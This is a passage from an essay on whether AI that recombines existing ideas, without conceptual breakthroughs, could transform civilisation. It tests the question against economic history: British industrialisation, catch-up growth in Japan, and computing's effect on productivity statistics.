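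The best reply is that people and institutions cannot speed up to match. At 2 per cent growth, incomes double in about 35 years, or most of a working life. At 20 per cent, they double in less than four years, which is less time than a medical degree takes in many countries. Societies often adapt to new technology as young people train for new jobs and older people retire, but that process would be far too slow at 20 per cent growth. The Industrial Revolution was largely a change in the rate of growth, and historians still treat it as the start of a different kind of society.

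Speed can also change where a society ends up. Clancy gave 80,000 Hours the example of a cheap way to engineer viruses. If it arrived just before AI that could defend against them, a pandemic might kill most of humanity, but if it arrived just after, the danger might never materialise. Differences in speed between countries matter too. If one country made ninety years of military progress in a decade and its rivals did not, its advantage might be like that of a modern air force over First World War biplanes.

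East Asia offers some evidence that rapid change without new concepts can be transformative. Clancy and Besiroglu discuss the region's periods of double-digit growth. South Korea went from a poor farming society to a rich industrial one within about two generations, largely by adopting technologies that other countries already had. However, South Korea could copy richer countries, whereas AI would have to find new combinations of existing knowledge for the countries already in the lead.

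The argument that AI would only make inventions arrive sooner is therefore weak if the change is fast enough, because it assumes that inventions arrive in the same order and benefit everyone at the same pace. But this reply depends on premise 4, because people would live much as they did before if thousands of new drugs were still waiting for clinical trials.

### Which definitions premise 5 can satisfy

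People who agree about what will happen can still disagree about whether premise 5 holds if they define "transforming civilisation" differently. The table applies four definitions to four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Narrowly transformative | Transformative | Karnofsky's definition | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1.5 per cent higher by 2035, as Arnon projects | Not by itself | No | No | No |
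| AI surveillance makes dictatorships almost impossible to remove | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Output grows tenfold in thirty years | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Output grows sixfold in ten years | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

Premise 5 is easy to satisfy at the narrow level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of the AI that existed when they wrote, for example in surveillance or autonomous weapons, might be enough. The middle level is harder to reach, but a general-purpose technology on the scale of electricity would reach it even if growth stayed at 2 per cent.

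Karnofsky's definition and the growth threshold are both hard to meet, in different ways. The threshold excludes tenfold growth in thirty years, because that is only about 8 per cent a year. It would also exclude a great improvement in health or a permanent shift in power if output grew at its usual rate. Karnofsky's definition could include all of these, but someone would have to judge whether each was comparable to industrialisation.

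## Industrialisation as a test case

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI uses the Industrial Revolution as a yardstick. Historians usually date the revolution in Britain from the 1760s to the 1830s. If it came mostly from combining and refining existing ideas, it would be a precedent for civilisational change without conceptual breakthroughs.

### Macroinventions and microinventions

The economic historian Joel Mokyr uses the term *macroinvention* for an unusually new idea that makes many further improvements worth pursuing. *Microinventions* are the smaller steps that remove an invention's faults, adapt it to new uses or combine it with other things. *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* (Meisenzahl and Mokyr, 2012) uses a wider category of major inventions, which includes machines that had a large economic effect without any dramatic new insight.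 One of its examples is Samuel Crompton's mule, a spinning machine.

A macroinvention need not be a conceptual breakthrough. Meisenzahl and Mokyr count cotton spinning among Britain's macroinventions, but the spinning jenny, which the weaver James Hargreaves built in the 1760s, used nothing unfamiliar to a village carpenter. The first jenny's wheel turned eight spindles instead of the usual one, and a sliding clamp replaced the spinner's fingers in drawing out the fibres. The aim was familiar too, since people in the trade already wanted more yarn from each spinner.

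Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 owed more to science. Steam filled a cylinder below a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston down, and a beam turned this movement into the upward stroke of a pump. In the 1640s Evangelista Torricelli had argued that air has weight and presses on everything beneath it. Until then, most scholars had explained suction by saying that nature abhors a vacuum. The new concept let people ask how hard the air pressed, which is about 15 pounds per square inch. With a perfect vacuum, that would put more than two tons of force on a piston 21 inches across, like Newcomen's. Nobody knows how much of this science Newcomen, a Dartmouth tradesman, had read.

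Thomas Newcomen's steam engine wasted fuel because each stroke cooled the cylinder, which then had to be reheated. In 1765 James Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. An engine with this improvement needed about 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that took a Newcomen engine 30. Watt was fixing a known fault in an existing machine. He had learned from Joseph Black about latent heat, the heat that steam gives up as it condenses, but later denied that the condenser had come from Black's theory. Engelsberg Ideas' *Joel Mokyr's economy of ideas* gives science a more general role, through the public lectures and demonstrations that spread Newton's physics among people like Watt.

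The railway combined rails and steam engines, both of which mines already used. Wagons had carried coal along wooden rails since about 1600, and in the early nineteenth century engineers put high-pressure steam engines on wheels to pull the wagons. Almost all the engineers who developed the locomotive between 1803 and 1830 had started out in mining.

| Invention | What it joined or refined | New concept |
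|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny, 1760s | The spinning wheel, with more spindles | None |
| Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Boiler, piston and mine pump | Relied on atmospheric pressure, from the 1640s |
| Watt's separate condenser, 1765 | Newcomen's engine | None strictly needed |
| Steam railway, 1804–30 | Mine wagonway and high-pressure engine | None |

All four are interpolative by the working definition, although Newcomen's engine probably needed a conceptual breakthrough made about seventy years earlier, much as the transistor needed quantum theory.

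New concepts mattered more to steam power later. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003) describes how engineers turned to higher pressures, which cut coal use to 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth. Arthur Woolf had pioneered high-pressure engines in Cornwall in the early 1800s without a theory of why they saved fuel. Engineers put much more effort into them after 1850, when physicists had worked out the theory of heat, a conceptual breakthrough that came partly from studying steam engines. Steam power therefore began with recombination, but we cannot tell how far it would have got on recombination alone.

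### The people who made inventions work

Turning a drawing into a working engine took a great deal of metalwork. Watt complained in 1765 that his main obstacle in building engines was always "smith-work", and he did not have engines in commercial use until 1776. He needed John Wilkinson, an ironmaster who could bore cylinders accurately, and gifted employees such as William Murdoch.

Meisenzahl and Mokyr argue that Britain's advantage lay in people like these. They call those who improved and debugged inventions *tweakers*, and the skilled workers who built, installed and maintained machines *implementers*. The two groups together were perhaps the most skilled 3 to 5 per cent of the labour force, tens of thousands of millwrights, clockmakers, instrument makers and mechanics. Without them, a great inventor would have produced only curiosities, as Leonardo da Vinci did.

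Most of these workers left no record, but Meisenzahl and Mokyr collected biographies of 759 who had made at least some improvement. About a quarter worked in textiles. Among those whose education is known, two-thirds had been apprentices and a quarter had gone to university. Over 40 per cent of the 759 never took out a patent, so patent statistics miss many of the small improvements that matter here.

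The database contains only people active in Britain, so it cannot show that Britain had more or better craftsmen than France. Meisenzahl and Mokyr base that claim on foreigners' opinions and on the movement of people and ideas. A Swiss visitor wrote in 1727 that English workmen were not inventive but were admirable at improving what the French and Germans had invented. Britain was the first to make good use of several continental inventions, including Nicolas Robert's paper-making machine, Claude Berthollet's bleaching process and Nicolas Appert's method of preserving food. British mechanics went to work on the Continent, although this was illegal until 1824.

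If this is right, a country can lead an industrial revolution without being especially good at coming up with new ideas, which lends some support to premise 2. There is similar evidence from a later industry, oil refining, where John Enos reported in 1962 that most of the productivity growth had come from improving processes after their invention.

But Meisenzahl and Mokyr do not think small improvements would have been enough. They say that a series of microinventions with no change in the underlying approach was "doomed to bog down into diminishing returns". They point out that Europe had had sophisticated craftsmen since the late Middle Ages, so if tweaking alone could have caused an industrial revolution, one should have happened sooner.

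The delay has another possible explanation, since the combinatorial models of the take-off predict a long quiet period even when nothing is missing. The argument also shows less about the need for new concepts than it seems to, because Meisenzahl and Mokyr think the craftsmen needed major inventions, and some of these were plainly recombinations. Crompton's mule, for example, got its name because it was a cross between the jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame. So even if microinventions run out, another recombination might restart them.

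### Useful knowledge against wages and coal

Historians who agree about what the inventions were still disagree about why they appeared in Britain. In his 2009 book on the subject, Robert Allen stresses that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so it paid to develop machines that used coal and capital to save labour.

Suppose that each year a machine costs its owner 100 shillings and saves 150 days of work. The owner gains 50 shillings a year if workers earn a shilling a day, but loses 25 if they earn half a shilling. An inventor in a country with the lower wage may be just as clever, but has no reason to spend years perfecting such a machine.

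Mokyr argues that the main cause of industrialisation was the growth and spread of *useful knowledge*, which covers craft methods and measurements as well as scientific theories. *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth* (Mokyr, 2005) traces it to a seventeenth-century programme, inspired by Francis Bacon, to apply the study of nature to practical problems. Eighteenth-century societies, lectures and books then made the results available to people who could use them.

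Mokyr argues against Allen that wages and fuel prices may affect the direction of invention but not its rate. High wages could explain why inventors chose to save labour, but not why they were able to invent so much. Britain also got better at mining coal and at using water power, and cheap coal explains neither. The essay *The Last Crusade* mentions another of his arguments, that only 3.7 per cent of British patentees gave saving labour as their aim. This is weak evidence, because inventors had good reason not to say that their machines would put people out of work.

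The two explanations have different implications for AI that can recombine existing knowledge but not produce new concepts. If Allen is right, invention depends on whether it is worth the cost, and AI could change that calculation a great deal by making design cheaper. If a machine cost a tenth as much to design, it would be worth designing for a market a tenth of the size. AI would tend to produce inventions wherever they could save something expensive, without needing a new theory.

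Mokyr's explanation is less favourable, because existing knowledge limits how far people can improve a technique. He imagines progress stopping with the techniques of 1750 to 1800. Europe would have moved from wool to cotton, from muscle power to inefficient steam engines, and from expensive to plentiful iron, and then stayed there. Growth economists would call that a level effect. Mokyr thinks growth continued because the knowledge behind the techniques kept expanding.

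However, much of what Mokyr calls useful knowledge contains no new concepts. Engineers added to it, for example, by measuring which shape of waterwheel worked best. An AI system that could run experiments might do the same, and language models could be even better at Mokyr's other requirement, getting knowledge to people who can use it. But such systems lack the practical skills that nobody wrote down, such as those that puddlers learned by stirring molten iron by hand.

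Allen also thinks some inventions lead to much more than others. A published comment on *Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* quotes his view that an invention's social benefits include "the door it opens to further improvements". Cheap iron and the steam engine led to many further improvements, whereas French advances in paper, glass and knitting did not. Thousands of AI-generated inventions could therefore have very little overall effect if they were all like the French ones.

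### How fast the British economy changed

Economists once thought that growth took off suddenly. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated in 1962 that output per worker grew by 1.3 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830, which would have raised it by almost half in thirty years. Crafts and Knick Harley revised this sharply downwards in work published between 1982 and 1992. Stephen Broadberry and his colleagues have since built up newer data from the output of each sector, and these support the revision. Crafts (2019) explains that Deane and Cole had used an unsuitable price index to convert incomes into real output. For example, if incomes double while prices stay the same, real output has doubled, but an index that wrongly shows prices falling by a fifth would put real output at two and a half times its earlier level.

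The table gives more recent estimates from Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. All figures are percentages per year.

| Period | Growth of output | Growth of output per worker | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | 1.2 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.6 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 1830–1860 | 2.3 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Output per worker rose by only about 10 per cent between 1800 and 1830, and by 64 per cent in the ninety years from 1770. A second method, based on wages, profits and rents, gives somewhat faster TFP growth, reaching 0.83 per cent a year after 1830. Crafts's *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution* draws on new employment evidence, which implies that industrial workers' productivity grew faster than the revisions of the 1980s had suggested, though still more slowly than earlier writers claimed.

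Growth was slow partly because the famous inventions affected only a few industries. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed 13.4 per cent of workers. The population was also growing unusually fast, by 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820. Crafts calculates that in earlier centuries this growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but real earnings rose by 12 per cent over those fifty years.

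Some people also went through sharper changes than the averages show. The mechanisation of spinning made yarn cheap, and the number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Then the power loom replaced them, and by 1850 only 43,000 were left. Handloom weavers' weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830.

Crafts estimated that steam power at first added very little to the growth of output per worker, counting both investment in engines and railways and improvements in them.

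| Period | Steam's contribution, percentage points a year | Steam horsepower in Britain at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 35,000 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 160,000 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 | about 500,000 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 | 2.1 million |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 | 9.7 million (in 1907) |

Steam made its largest contribution nearly a century after Watt's patent of 1769. Waterwheels remained cheaper for many purposes, and steam did not catch up with water as a source of power until 1830. Even the main advances in textile machinery had come from people using other kinds of power. Between 1830 and 1850 most of steam's contribution came from railways, which needed so much investment that by 1855 their capital was worth 30 per cent of a year's national output.

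These figures are evidence against the idea that a single machine transformed the economy within a few years. They fit better with many modest improvements in many trades, although TFP is a remainder and cannot show which improvements raised productivity. Britain took about eighty years to get from Watt's engine to large gains from steam, so this precedent gives little reason to expect rapid effects from AI.

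### When sustained growth began

The acceleration looks more gradual still in a longer series. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population. Their simplest version is

log(real wage) = constant + log(productivity) − *α* × log(population)

The number *α* measures how much production depends on land. Since the amount of land is fixed, more people means less land for each worker and lower wages. The plagues that followed 1300 roughly halved the population by 1450, and wages rose. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown between those dates, the same population would have earned more. After 1630, wages and population began to rise together, so something other than a falling population was raising wages.

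The full model also allows for investment and population change. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2 per cent *per decade* from 1600 to 1800 and about 5 per cent per decade from 1810 to 1860. The last figure is roughly 0.5 per cent a year, close to what Crafts finds for the same decades by a different method. An earlier series by Gregory Clark had implied that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the difference to their data and method, and partly to an error in the best-known version of Clark's series.

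Their result for the last period depends heavily on how they treat coal. Horses, firewood and human muscle all need land to grow food or trees, but coal does not. Coal provided about half the energy used in England and Wales in 1700 and 92 per cent in 1850, when total energy use was almost eleven times as high. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore let *α* fall after 1760, from 0.54 to 0.29. If they hold it constant, productivity growth in the industrial period comes out at 16 per cent per decade, three times as fast as when *α* falls. They say that whether the escape from land counts as productivity or as a change in the structure of the economy depends on how detailed the model is. If AI similarly freed production from its dependence on human labour, measured productivity might capture only part of the effect.

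A start around 1600 suggests that slow improvement began a century before Newcomen's engine and more than eighty years before Newton's *Principia*. Bouscasse and colleagues list printing and literacy, the Reformation, the decline of feudalism and foreign trade as possible causes. Because productivity in their model includes the effects of trade and institutions, we cannot tell from the date whether new concepts, new combinations or neither started growth.

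### Countries that industrialised later

Later industrialisers offer much better evidence that change can be fast and transformative without new concepts, since most of the techniques they needed already existed. At first they acquired these techniques by hiring people who knew them. John Holker took skilled Lancashire workers to the cotton industry in Rouen, and in 1756 the French government put him in charge of foreign manufactures, with orders to recruit more. William Cockerill and his sons built machines at Verviers in Belgium. As late as 1840, most directors and foremen in the cotton mills around Vienna were English or Scottish. Japan did much the same in 1872, when its government opened a silk mill at Tomioka with French machinery and instructors.

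Countries that industrialised later often grew faster. According to the economic historian Angus Maddison, Japan's income per person grew by about 8 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973. At that rate, income per person rises in six to seven years by the same proportion as Britain's output per worker rose from 1770 to 1860. South Korea and then China also had decades of very fast growth. Engineers in these countries adapted borrowed technology and sometimes improved on it, but hardly anything in the transformation of Japanese life before 1973 required a concept that was new to the world. This is the strongest historical case for large change without conceptual breakthroughs.

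The obvious objection is that someone else had to set the frontier. A simple formula for catch-up growth shows why this matters:

growth of follower = growth of leader + *c* × log(leader's income / follower's income)

Here *c* is the speed of catching up, and the logarithm is natural. Suppose the leader grows by 2 per cent a year and *c* is 3 per cent.

| Follower's income as a share of the leader's | Follower's growth per year |
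|---|---|
| One-eighth | 8.2% |
| One-quarter | 6.2% |
| One-half | 4.1% |
| Equal | 2.0% |

A follower's growth slows as it closes the gap with the leader, as Japan's did. If the leader stopped growing, the follower would eventually stop too. Catching up therefore raises the level of a country's income, possibly by a very large amount, but not its long-run growth rate.

AI could produce growth like this only if there is a gap for it to close, and there is certainly one between the best methods in use and the methods most people use. Average income worldwide is roughly a quarter to a third of the American level after adjusting for prices, so bringing every country up to that level would triple or quadruple world output without any new ideas. But ignorance of the methods cannot be the main obstacle, because textbooks and foreign machines have been on sale in poor countries for decades. Poor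 countries also lack capital, experienced managers, reliable electricity or honest courts, and AI would help with some of these more than others.

The richest countries have nobody to copy, so the gap they could close is between what they do now and what existing science would allow. Japanese engineers could visit a steel mill in Pittsburgh and see that the technology worked. There is no working example of the best battery that today's chemistry allows, and nobody knows how much better it would be than current ones. The comparison with Japan therefore supports the claim that people and institutions can absorb very rapid technological change, but it doesn't show whether recombination could supply enough of that change in the richest countries.

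### Limits of the analogy

Every country that has industrialised did so while new concepts were still appearing. While Britain was refining the steam engine, chemists were working out the theory of elements and Michael Faraday was discovering how magnets could produce electric currents. Later industries, such as electric power and synthetic dyes, drew on such discoveries. One can classify the early machines as recombinations of existing knowledge, but we can't observe how Britain would have developed without discoveries like Faraday's.

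The timing may not carry over either. Steam was slow partly because engineers lacked accurate tools and a theory of heat. American industry got its main boost from electricity about 40 years after the first commercial power stations, half as long as British industry waited for its boost from steam. AI might spread even faster because copying software takes seconds, but someone would still have to build the machines it designs. In Britain, the people who improved machines often also installed and repaired them, and they noticed faults through this hands-on work. An AI system that proposes improvements from written descriptions would lack such experience unless people or instruments supplied it.

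Besiroglu, whose case for explosive growth rests partly on earlier accelerations, has warned against explaining the Industrial Revolution by a single input. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Power did increase enormously, but agriculture, transport, law, finance and cities also changed, and he thinks AI will likewise be one part of a wider transformation. British figures support his view. The power available from steam, water and wind roughly quadrupled between 1760 and 1830, while output per worker rose by only about a quarter from 1770 to 1830. Canal engineers, for example, could not start digging without an Act of Parliament, investors and a way to buy land from hundreds of owners.

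## Computing as a test case

Conceptual breakthroughs are easier to separate from later recombination in computing than in steam power. Computing's main new concepts appeared between 1928 and 1948, decades before the products that most people came to use. Computers then spread to almost every industry, which makes them a good test of how much a widely used technology can raise growth.

### The concepts and the engineering

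In 1936 Alan Turing described a *universal machine*, which can carry out any calculation that any other computing machine can, if given a description of that machine. This made instructions a kind of data, which is why one phone can work as a camera, a map and a chess opponent. The universal machine counts as a conceptual breakthrough because it let mathematicians ask new questions, such as which other problems no machine can solve, even though Turing was answering a question they had already posed, about whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement is provable.

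Claude Shannon, who worked at Bell Labs, published a theory of information in 1948. He measured information in *bits*, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. He also proved that a noisy channel has a maximum rate at which people can send information with almost no errors:

maximum rate = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

Shannon's formula limits a telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise to about 30,000 bits a second. Modems reached that speed in the mid-1990s, after engineers had spent nearly fifty years approaching the limit he had calculated.

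The transistor relied on the quantum theory of crystals, which physicists began to develop in 1928. The theory explains why silicon conducts electricity under some conditions and not others. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, by the economist Dale Jorgenson in Issues in Science and Technology, starts the history of modern information technology with the transistor itself, which Bell Labs built in 1947.

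Most later progress in computing was engineering. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, so the number doubled about every two years. Engineers achieved this mainly by printing ever smaller patterns on silicon. New physics still helped occasionally. In 1988 physicists discovered that the electrical resistance of some very thin magnetic layers changes sharply in a magnetic field, and within ten years manufacturers were using the effect to read hard disks.

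Engineers might have developed the computer without Turing's theory. Konrad Zuse built a programmable computer from telephone relays in Berlin in 1941, apparently without knowing of the theory.

### The spreadsheet and the World Wide Web

Dan Bricklin thought of an electronic spreadsheet in 1978, when he was a business student at Harvard. If a lecturer changed one number in a financial table on the blackboard, he had to recalculate all the numbers that depended on it. Bricklin and Bob Frankston wrote VisiCalc, a program that did this automatically, and it went on sale for the Apple II computer in 1979. It combined the accountant's ruled sheet, the calculator and the on-screen editing of word processors, which Bricklin had helped to develop. Some large computers already ran budgeting programs with rows and columns.

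The VisiCalc spreadsheet is interpolative by the working definition. Its best candidate for a new concept is a cell that contains a rule instead of a number, which let people who had never learned to program tell a computer what to calculate. But programmers had long used variables that depend on other variables, and managers already knew they wanted faster budgets. The spreadsheet still changed office work, because a manager who could recalculate a plan in seconds could compare dozens of plans instead of one or two.

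Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web in 1989 because researchers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, kept documents on incompatible computers, and information was lost when people left. *Hypertext*, in which readers follow links from one document to another, dated from the 1960s, and the Internet already let distant computers exchange data. Berners-Lee combined the two and added an address for every document, a simple format for pages and a set of rules for requesting them.

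Berners-Lee also made the Web simpler than some earlier hypertext systems, which kept a central record of links so that none would break. Anyone could link to any page without permission, so the Web could grow without anyone managing it, although some links led nowhere. Its value was not obvious even to specialists, and in 1991 a hypertext conference rejected his paper and offered him only a demonstration. An AI system that proposed thousands of such combinations would have the same difficulty getting people to notice the good ones.

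Reading documents on the Web required no new concept, but shopping there probably did. Cryptographers had long assumed that two people must share a secret key before they can exchange coded messages, which would have made it hard to send a card number safely to an unfamiliar shop. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to agree on a key over a line that anyone can tap. Their method can reasonably be called a conceptual breakthrough, and web browsers adopted methods of this kind in the 1990s.

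### Solow's paradox and the surge of the 1990s

American companies spent billions of dollars on computers in the 1970s and 1980s, but productivity grew more slowly than before. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, *The Productivity J-Curve*, 2018). Economists call this pattern the Solow paradox.

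Productivity growth then rose sharply and fell back. *Productivity and Potential Output before, during, and after the Great Recession* (Fernald, 2012) used a statistical test to find when the average growth rate changed.

| Period | Growth of output per hour in American business, per cent a year |
|---|---|
| 1973 to early 1997 | 1.5 |
| Early 1997 to late 2003 | 3.6 |
| Late 2003 to mid-2012 | 1.6 |

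Other economists date the surge to 1995–2004, when output per hour grew by about 3.2 per cent a year. On either set of dates, output per hour ended about 15 per cent higher than if it had kept growing at the earlier rate.

To estimate how much of this came from computers, economists multiply the growth in computing equipment by its share of national income. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, calculate that the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 per cent a year in the early 1990s but earned only 1.4 per cent of business income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of about a quarter of a percentage point a year. They think there was never much of a paradox, because computers were too small a part of the economy to have had a large effect.

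The income share is an estimate. Nobody can directly observe what a computer earns, so Oliner and Sichel assume that it earns enough to cover its costs plus the same net return as other equipment. In 1997 a personal computer lost about 30 per cent of its value to depreciation and another 34 per cent to falling prices. With a net return of 4 per cent, a $1,000 computer must have earned its owner about $680 that year. The method would still record a sizeable contribution if firms were wasting money on computers they did not need.

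Oliner and Sichel estimate that labour productivity grew about 1 percentage point a year faster in the late 1990s than in the early 1990s, and that computing accounted for two-thirds of the increase. Almost half a point came from firms using more computers, software and communication equipment. Another quarter of a point came from making computers and their chips more efficiently.

Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, also found that computing's contribution to output growth had risen. They estimated that computer hardware added 0.46 percentage points a year in the late 1990s, more than five times as much as before 1973, and that software and communication equipment added another 0.3 points. But they traced much of the faster TFP growth to the industries that made the equipment. Finance and other services bought a lot of this equipment, yet their productivity grew slowly,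 perhaps partly because their output is hard to measure.

Robert Gordon went further and argued in 1999 that computer manufacturing explained the whole acceleration, after allowing for the business cycle and changes in how statisticians measured prices. Oliner and Sichel reproduce his calculation with newer data. Productivity in computer manufacturing grew by 25.1 per cent a year before the surge and 35.1 per cent during it, while the industry's share of business output rose from 0.9 to 1.5 per cent. Its contribution therefore rose by

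0.015 × 35.1 − 0.009 × 25.1 = 0.3 percentage points

Gordon had originally estimated that the underlying acceleration was also about 0.3 points, which left no acceleration to attribute to firms that used computers. Revised data raised his estimate to about 0.5 points, which weakened this conclusion. Fernald cites later work that found faster TFP growth in industries that used computers as well as in those that made them.

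These findings matter for premise 2. If Gordon was mostly right, the surge came largely from making an existing product cheaper and faster, a kind of interpolative innovation with a narrow effect. If the later work is right, the surge also came partly from thousands of firms finding new uses for computers.

### David's comparison with electrification

The economic historian Paul David thought the paradox had a precedent. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compares computers with the electric dynamo, which also took decades to raise productivity noticeably.

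A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned a long shaft along the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to each machine, so owners had to turn the whole shaft to run even one machine. They often built upwards to keep the shafts short, and placed machines where the belts could reach them instead of where the work required them.

Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The larger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor. They could then build on a single floor, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the others. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1919. Owners had little reason to demolish a working factory, and architects and managers had to learn how to design the new kind.

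The electric motor was already known when factories began giving each machine its own motor, so the delay came from recombining the motor with buildings and methods of work, not from waiting for a new concept. If computers followed the same path, firms would have used them first for existing paperwork and reorganised later.

David (1989) warned that the analogy would have many limitations if taken very literally. Oliner and Sichel also note that some economists question whether learning to use new equipment is enough of a burden to slow the whole economy, and that models of the delay depend heavily on their assumptions about learning.

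The comparison with electrification was a better forecast at first than it has been since. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) saw signs of faster TFP growth ahead. The surge was already under way by then, but it later ended. In *Will history repeat itself?*, Chad Syverson responded that productivity growth had also slowed partway through electrification before accelerating a second time. But American TFP grew by only 0.4 per cent a year from 2005 to 2017, so any second acceleration from computing had not arrived by then.

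### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors turned the idea of costly reorganisation into a model. Official statistics count the wages of the people who train workers, redesign processes and develop new products around a general-purpose technology, but miss much of what those people create. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, following a J-shaped curve.

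Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes 10 units a year. In the second and third years, 10 of them stop making goods and redesign the firm around its computers. Their work is worth 100 units a year, the same as the goods they would have made. Once they have finished, the redesign raises output by 20 units a year, a return of 10 per cent.

| Year | Workers making goods | Measured output | Unmeasured investment | Measured output per worker |
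|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 90 | 900 | 100 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 90 | 900 | 100 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 1,020 | 0 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 100 | 1,020 | 0 | 10.2 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent and then rises by 13 per cent, but the firm's true efficiency stays the same. The firm gives up 200 units of goods to create something of equal value, and then earns an ordinary return on it.

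For the whole economy, the amount by which official TFP growth is too low is

(m − 1) × s × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Here *s* is measured investment in the technology as a share of output, and *m* is the total value created by each measured dollar of that investment. If *s* is 2 per cent, *m* is 10, and investment grows by 8 per cent a year while capital grows by 3 per cent, official growth is too low by 0.9 percentage points. If investment and capital grow at the same rate, the error disappears, however large the hidden investment is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a large error from software but almost none from R&D, because R&D investment and capital grew at similar rates.

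The size of the error depends on *m*, which they infer from share prices. A 2002 estimate suggested that each dollar of computer equipment was associated with about $12 of a firm's market value, and they used $10. The value beyond the equipment itself might reflect training and reorganisation, but it might also reflect monopoly profits or investors' excessive optimism.

The revised results in the paper's later abstract put true TFP 11.3 per cent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. Hidden investment of that size is worth trillions of dollars, but it does not explain either slowdown. The gap between true and official TFP became noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow's remark. In the 2018 version, which made larger corrections, TFP growth fell by 1.23 percentage points after 2004 on the official figures and by 1.68 on the corrected ones,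 because hidden investment had been growing even faster during the surge. The model shows how a paradox like Solow's could arise, but computers' small share of the economy explains the original one better.

### Changed lives and unchanged growth

In *U.S. Productivity Growth: The Slowdown Has Returned After a Temporary Revival* (International Productivity Monitor, 2013), Gordon interprets the slowdown after 2004 to mean that computing gave growth only a temporary boost. Fernald likewise describes the effect of information technology as a "drawn-out level effect". Fernald's statistical test dates the slowdown to before the financial crisis, so the crisis cannot have started it. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk on the same research, counts slowdowns in 27 of 32 countries, so the slowdown was not limited to America.

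On this reading, computing changed how people live but had little effect on how fast they get richer. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) puts the average growth of American labour productivity since 1889 at about 2.25 per cent a year. Apart from the surge, growth in the computer age has been below that. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy goes further and says that computers cannot be seen in GDP at all.

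Other changes are easy to see. People carry devices that let them talk to almost anyone for almost nothing, and millions work in jobs that exist only because of software. Warfare has changed as much. In 1941 a British report found that only about a third of the bomber crews who thought they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Modern guided bombs usually land within a few metres of their target. By Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definitions, these changes are enough to make computing transformative, but not radically transformative.

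One possible objection is that the slowdown reflects faulty statistics, since GDP misses much of the value of free services and better equipment. But when Byrne (2016) and his co-authors corrected for some of these errors, the slowdown became slightly larger, because the errors had mattered even more from 1995 to 2004.

A better objection is that growth might have fallen without computers. Byrne and colleagues estimate that information technology contributed 0.64 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 2004 and 2012, more than a third of the total. Without it, firms would have invested some of the money they spent on it in other things, so growth would not have fallen by the full amount. But if ideas in other fields were getting harder to find, computing could have made a large and lasting contribution even though the growth rate stayed steady.

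Computing therefore supports premise 2 much better than premise 4. People spent decades recombining a few concepts in valuable ways, and software is unusually easy to copy and combine. Even so, the surge in productivity came about half a century after the first electronic computers and lasted less than ten years.

### Replacing labour instead of assisting it

Computers have completely replaced some workers, including most telephone operators and typists, and the people, once called "computers", who did calculations by hand. But computers left most other work to people, and Besiroglu argues that this is why they did not accelerate growth.

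AI could have a larger effect if it could also do the remaining work. In Byrne and colleagues' figures for 2005 to 2012, hardware, software and communication equipment earned about 6 per cent of American business income, and workers earned about 66 per cent. By the method economists used for computers, if the equipment grew 10 percentage points faster each year, it would add about 0.6 points to output growth. If AI systems could do everything that workers do, and made the effective workforce grow 10 points faster, they would add about 6.6 points.

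That calculation holds only for fairly small changes, and only if AI can replace people in nearly all their tasks. If it can't, the tasks that still need people would limit the gains, as in the weak-link model. The difference between AI and earlier computers therefore depends on how many kinds of work AI can do, which is a separate question from whether it can come up with new concepts.

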